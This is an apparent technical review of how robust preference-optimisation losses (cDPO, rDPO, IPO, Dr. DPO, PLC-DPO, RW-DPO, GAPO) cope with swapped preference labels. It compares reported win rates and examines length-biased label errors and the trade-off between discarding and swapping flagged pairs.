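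A wrong guess at the flip rate can leave the rDPO loss without a minimum. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A and 5% of the marks are swapped, so A receives 86% of the recorded marks. With ε set to 25%, rDPO treats this as a true preference of (0.86 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 122%. No margin can produce a preference above 100%, so the loss has no minimum even with unlimited marks. Both rates are plausible for HH-RLHF, where clear slips seem to affect less than 5% of the marks, while reward-model votes cast doubt on a quarter of them.

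### How the corrections perform

Luo and colleagues compared five methods on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three random seeds. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate of added swaps. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO evaluate each pair individually. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on data without added swaps.

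| Method | No added swaps | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered part of the loss, and cDPO made it worse at every flip rate. That is the order the best margins predict. These are results after two epochs. After one epoch, DPO, cDPO and rDPO averaged within about a point of each other. This makes sense, because near a margin of zero the three losses push in the same direction and differ mainly by a constant factor, which the Adam family of optimisers largely cancels.

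cDPO also performed poorly in other tests. In *PLC-DPO*, it scored below plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons after training on UltraFeedback without added swaps. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that it did poorly when most pairs had only a moderate majority for one answer, and proposes an explanation unrelated to noise.

The explanation rests on a toy problem with 100 possible actions and a reward that rises or falls steadily across them. The training data have two peaks, one of them where the reward is low. The researchers fitted a reward with each loss, then multiplied the data distribution by the exponential of that reward to get the final policy. cDPO matched the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy's most likely action stayed in the low-reward region. DPO moved probability to actions with high reward. An accurate, modest reward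 may be too weak to outweigh a peak in the data, while an exaggerated one can outweigh it. A language model that always picks the most likely next token would face the same problem.

The results from Luo and colleagues fit this account rather well. With 30% of preference labels swapped, cDPO ordered 66.9% of clean test pairs correctly, the most of any method tested, but had the lowest win rate. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO ordered about 61% correctly and had the highest win rates. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor substitute for judging what a model writes, at least in this setting.

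The unbiased-alignment study by Wang and colleagues also found that several corrected losses beat plain DPO when preference labels were randomly flipped. I consider it established that the loss can partly correct for random flips when their rate is known, and that cDPO is usually the wrong way to do it.

### A finite target and a discount for high losses

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) needs no flip rate. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, where x is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's:

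IPO loss = ( x − 1/(2β) )²

At a beta of 0.1, the target for x is 5, so a model that memorises a label multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 148. If many people label the same pair and 20% of the labels are swapped, the targets of +5 and −5 average to 3. Keeping the target finite and shrinking it in this way requires no estimate of the noise.

But the gradient of a squared loss grows with a pair's distance from its target. It is four times as large at x = −15 as at zero, while DPO's gradient weight can never exceed twice its starting value. IPO therefore limits where a swapped pair can end up, but gives it even more influence if the model has already learned the opposite preference. IPO also seems to perform worse than DPO on ordinary data. In *Learning Where It Matters*, with no added swaps, its length-controlled win rates were 4 to 8 points below DPO's for all four starting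 models.

Dr. DPO, where "Dr." stands for distributionally robust, goes after those high-loss pairs directly:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ · log( average of exp( −ℓ(m) / β′ ) )

The average runs over the pairs, and β′ is a setting separate from beta. In the gradient, each pair's usual DPO weight is multiplied by exp(−ℓ(m) / β′) and then rescaled. When β′ is 1, this factor is σ(m), and a pair at a margin of −4 has about 7% of the influence of a pair at zero, compared with almost twice the influence under plain DPO. A large β′ brings the loss back towards plain DPO, so the developer still has to choose how strongly to distrust pairs with a high loss.

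Dr. DPO's measured benefit under random swaps is modest. *PLC-DPO* compared it with plain DPO trained on the same swapped data. With 30% of the pairs swapped, Dr. DPO won 54% of comparisons on the Nectar dataset and 52% on ORPO-mix.

### Deciding pair by pair

Everything so far applies one rule to the whole dataset. PLC-DPO, short for posterior label correction, instead sorts each pair during training into three states: clean, flipped or tied. It starts from the margin, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation to get a score z. Each state then gets a score of its own:

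- clean: starting weight + z / τ₁
- flipped: starting weight − z / τ₁
- tied: starting weight − |z| / τ₂

A softmax turns the three scores into shares that sum to one. The clean share multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the flipped share multiplies the DPO loss with the preference reversed, and the tied share multiplies a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. The method blends the result with the ordinary DPO loss, which gets most of the weight early in training and whenever none of the three shares is clearly the largest.

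With the paper's default settings of 0.55 for τ₁ and 1.15 for τ₂, and equal starting weights, a pair one standard deviation below the average margin gets a flipped share of 91%. After blending at full strength, about 70% of its loss favours the opposite label. Because z is measured from the average margin, this can happen even to a pair that the model already ranks as labelled, but by a smaller margin than most.

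RW-DPO, the reliability-weighted method from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1:

P(recorded mark) = w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)

A pair with weight w = 1 trains as in plain DPO, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 its preference label is reversed. A penalty on −log w keeps most weights at exactly 1, and only pairs with clearly negative margins lose weight. The cut-off scales with the spread of the margins but is measured from zero rather than from their average. In the language-model runs, it was 0.85 robust standard deviations below zero. The other settings made full reversal impossible, so a doubted pair was at most nearly ignored.

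Win rates for both methods stayed steady as swaps increased, as the table above shows, but the diagnostics don't support the conclusion that the methods found and fixed the swapped pairs.

RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the swapped pairs and 11 to 13% of the others. At flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%, the share of flagged pairs that were actually swapped was 24, 40 and 50%. PLC-DPO looked even worse. When Luo and colleagues recomputed its corrections, swapped pairs received no more than their share. If so, finding swaps can't explain its success. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO, because they used its final model, which may have memorised the swapped labels, whereas for RW-DPO they had the weights from training itself. In the measurements *PLC-DPO* reports from training, a swapped pair ranked as more suspicious than an unmodified one about 73% of the time.

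Other results support the same conclusion. With no added swaps, both methods beat plain DPO by 3 to 4 points after two epochs and by about 11 after one. Neither method was robust after one epoch; RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46% to 32% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%.

UltraFeedback may already contain many wrong labels. In *PLC-DPO*, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of its labels, and PLC-DPO's flipped share predicted those disagreements fairly well. Removing the flipped state also eliminated most of the method's advantage. But the same reward model judged the main results, so a method that reverses the labels it disagrees with will naturally score well. A smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge still favoured PLC-DPO over DPO, in 57% and 61% of comparisons on two test sets, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain all of the advantage.

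The paper's broadest test covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the runner-up, labelled rDPO, won 55.5%. That label is confusing because the experimental section cites Park and colleagues for it, and their method is the length penalty, so I wouldn't count the rDPO result as evidence about the unbiased correction.

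The gains also depend on how noisy the data is, and a method that beats plain DPO on noisy data can lose to it when the preference labels are mostly right. With 30% of the labels swapped, PLC-DPO won 72% of comparisons on Nectar and 70% on ORPO-mix against DPO trained on the same labels. Without added swaps, it did no better than DPO on either dataset. ROPO, which filters out doubtful pairs, won 69% on both datasets with the swaps, but only 26% on Nectar without them.

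### When the errors follow a pattern

All these methods, in some form, treat a preference label as suspicious if it conflicts with what the model has learned from the other labels. That works when the other labels are reliable.

If the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs, swapping the labels on 20 random pairs still leaves it winning about half. If the 20 swapped pairs are all ones in which the longer answer was better, the shorter answer wins 70 of the 100, and a model can lower its loss by learning that shorter is better. The 30 labels that still favour the longer answer are all correct, but they conflict with this rule, so a correction will treat them as likely errors.

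Suppose for simplicity that the model can distinguish answers only by length. Plain DPO settles at a margin of ln(70/30), or 0.85, in favour of the shorter answer. With β′ at 1, Dr. DPO multiplies the weight of the majority's marks by 0.7 and that of the 30 correct marks by 0.3. This increases the margin, which lowers the second factor further, so the margin keeps growing without limit. rDPO with a flip rate of 30% also has no finite best margin. This behaviour would be right if the 30 minority marks were random errors, but here they are correct, so both methods push the model towards certainty in a biased preference. cDPO at the same rate would settle at 0.32, so its extra shrinkage helps in this one case.

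Something like this seems to happen in real models too, even though they use more than length and the swapped pairs will often contradict what they learn about content. *Learning Where It Matters* trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's data with swaps chosen by length, to create a preference for shorter answers. At swap rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO ordered fewer test pairs correctly than plain DPO. Its accuracy did not collapse in this way when the swaps were random.

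The paper's own method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), did best at every flip rate and declined smoothly. It builds on SimPO, so its margin M is the difference in average log-probability per token. For each batch, GAPO moves a copy of the model's parameters a small distance ρ in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin. It then measures how far each pair's own margin falls. To a first approximation, the fall is

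ρ · ‖∇M‖ · cos(angle between the pair's gradient and the batch's average gradient)

and a larger fall means a smaller weight. GAPO never asks whether the model agrees with the mark. By this formula, a correct mark that pulls against a bias shared by the batch would tend to have a small or negative fall, and so keep its weight. That may be why GAPO copes better with length-dependent swaps, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

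The evidence for GAPO is weaker than the ranking suggests. The length test measured accuracy on pairs, which moved in the opposite direction from win rates in experiments by Luo and colleagues. In the test that used generated text, with Mistral-7B and 20% random swaps, GAPO led SimPO by 2.7 points on length-controlled win rate. It led by 3.6 points without swaps, so much of its advantage was present without noise. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO.

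Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the limits of correction more clearly. They made label swaps more likely for pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the angle between the preference each method learned and the true one. With training on the correct labels, the angle was 9°.

| Marks swapped | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
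| 10% | 16° | 16° | 15° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 24° | 23° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 37° | 36° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 58° | 59° | 59° |

Correcting for an overall flip rate with rDPO only restores the size of the margins and does not improve the learned direction. Judging pairs individually helps slightly at low flip rates but does not help at 40%.

The researchers also describe a case that tuning would not fix. If the swapped pairs are exactly those on which the true preference and some other preference disagree, the resulting labels look like clean data from someone who holds the other preference. DPO moves towards that other preference, and RW-DPO stays there because it starts from a DPO fit.

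In one diagnostic, *PLC-DPO* swapped the marks on what the paper calls hard pairs instead of random ones. With 5% of marks swapped, the flipped share averaged 0.07 for the swapped pairs and 0.28 for the rest. A swapped pair ranked as more suspicious than an unmodified one only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure passed 50% only when 30% of marks were swapped. The paper emphasises that the method's total use of the flipped state rose with the flip rate, which is true, but at the lower rates the method usually ranked unmodified pairs as more suspicious than swapped ones.

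A more direct approach is to model the pattern of errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* uses features of each pair to estimate the chance that its labels were swapped. This could handle a length bias if the developer knows to include length as a feature. Luo and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee holds only if its model of the errors is correct.

### Discarding or swapping doubtful pairs

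Cleaning has a practical advantage over a corrected loss because someone can read the suspicious pairs before training begins. The developer then has to decide what to do with them, and the best choice depends on the precision of the flags, meaning the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

Swapping a flagged pair fixes a wrong mark but spoils a correct one, so it reduces the number of errors only if precision is above 50%. Discarding is much less demanding. It lowers the error rate whenever the flagged pairs are worse than the average pair. Applied to RW-DPO's flags on the language model, the arithmetic looks like this:

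| Wrong marks at the start | Precision of the flags | Wrong after discarding | Wrong after swapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 24% | 8% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 23% |
| 30% | 50% | 26% | 30% |

Flags this imprecise are good enough for a modest clean-up by discarding the flagged pairs, but reversing their labels would add errors or achieve nothing. Reversing works better when the errors are obvious. When Luo and colleagues simulated swapped labels only on pairs with a very clear winner, 91% of RW-DPO's flags were correct. A stricter setting, which reversed only the most strongly contradicted labels, was right at least 98% of the time and found between 27% and 85% of the swapped labels, depending on how clear the winners were. Reversing labels is therefore suited to little besides careless mistakes on easy pairs.

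Perplexity-based correction uses a small sample of trusted marks to try to flag suspect marks more accurately. Perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, measures how unlikely a text is under a model. The developer trains a helper model on the trusted pairs and uses it to compare the perplexities of the two answers in each remaining pair. If the average log-probability is −2.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, their perplexities are 7.4 and 3.3. The rejected answer is more likely per token under the helper, which makes the mark suspect. The developer can then take the pairs with the clearest differences, swap the marks that look wrong, add these pairs to the helper's training data, and repeat the process. The developer uses the final helper to decide which of the remaining marks to swap.

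This method avoids one weakness of the methods above because its standard comes from outside the noisy data. However, Meng and colleagues found that longer answers tend to have a higher average log-probability per token, and therefore a lower perplexity. Unless training on the trusted pairs corrects for this, the helper model may flag labels that favour short answers as suspect. In most datasets, those are the labels that counter the existing bias towards long answers.

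Reward models are another outside standard, and they need no trusted sample from the developer, but they do need a cut-off. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li chose the cut-off by the quality of the trained model, which requires an evaluation good enough to choose between the results. If the evaluation favours long answers, the developer will end up selecting the cleaning that leaves the most long answers in place. Luo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because they chose RW-DPO's cut-off by its loss on validation pairs.

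The cheapest safeguard is to have careful annotators relabel 100 of the flagged pairs and 100 random ones. This estimates the method's precision, the share of flagged pairs that are actually mislabeled, to within about 10 percentage points, and shows whether flagged pairs are any worse than the rest. If the developer suspects a length bias, they should sample flagged pairs where the shorter answer was chosen separately from those where the longer one was. If most of the flagged labels favoring short answers are correct, the method is removing correct examples that counter the bias, and it would be better to keep the pairs and balance the dataset by length.
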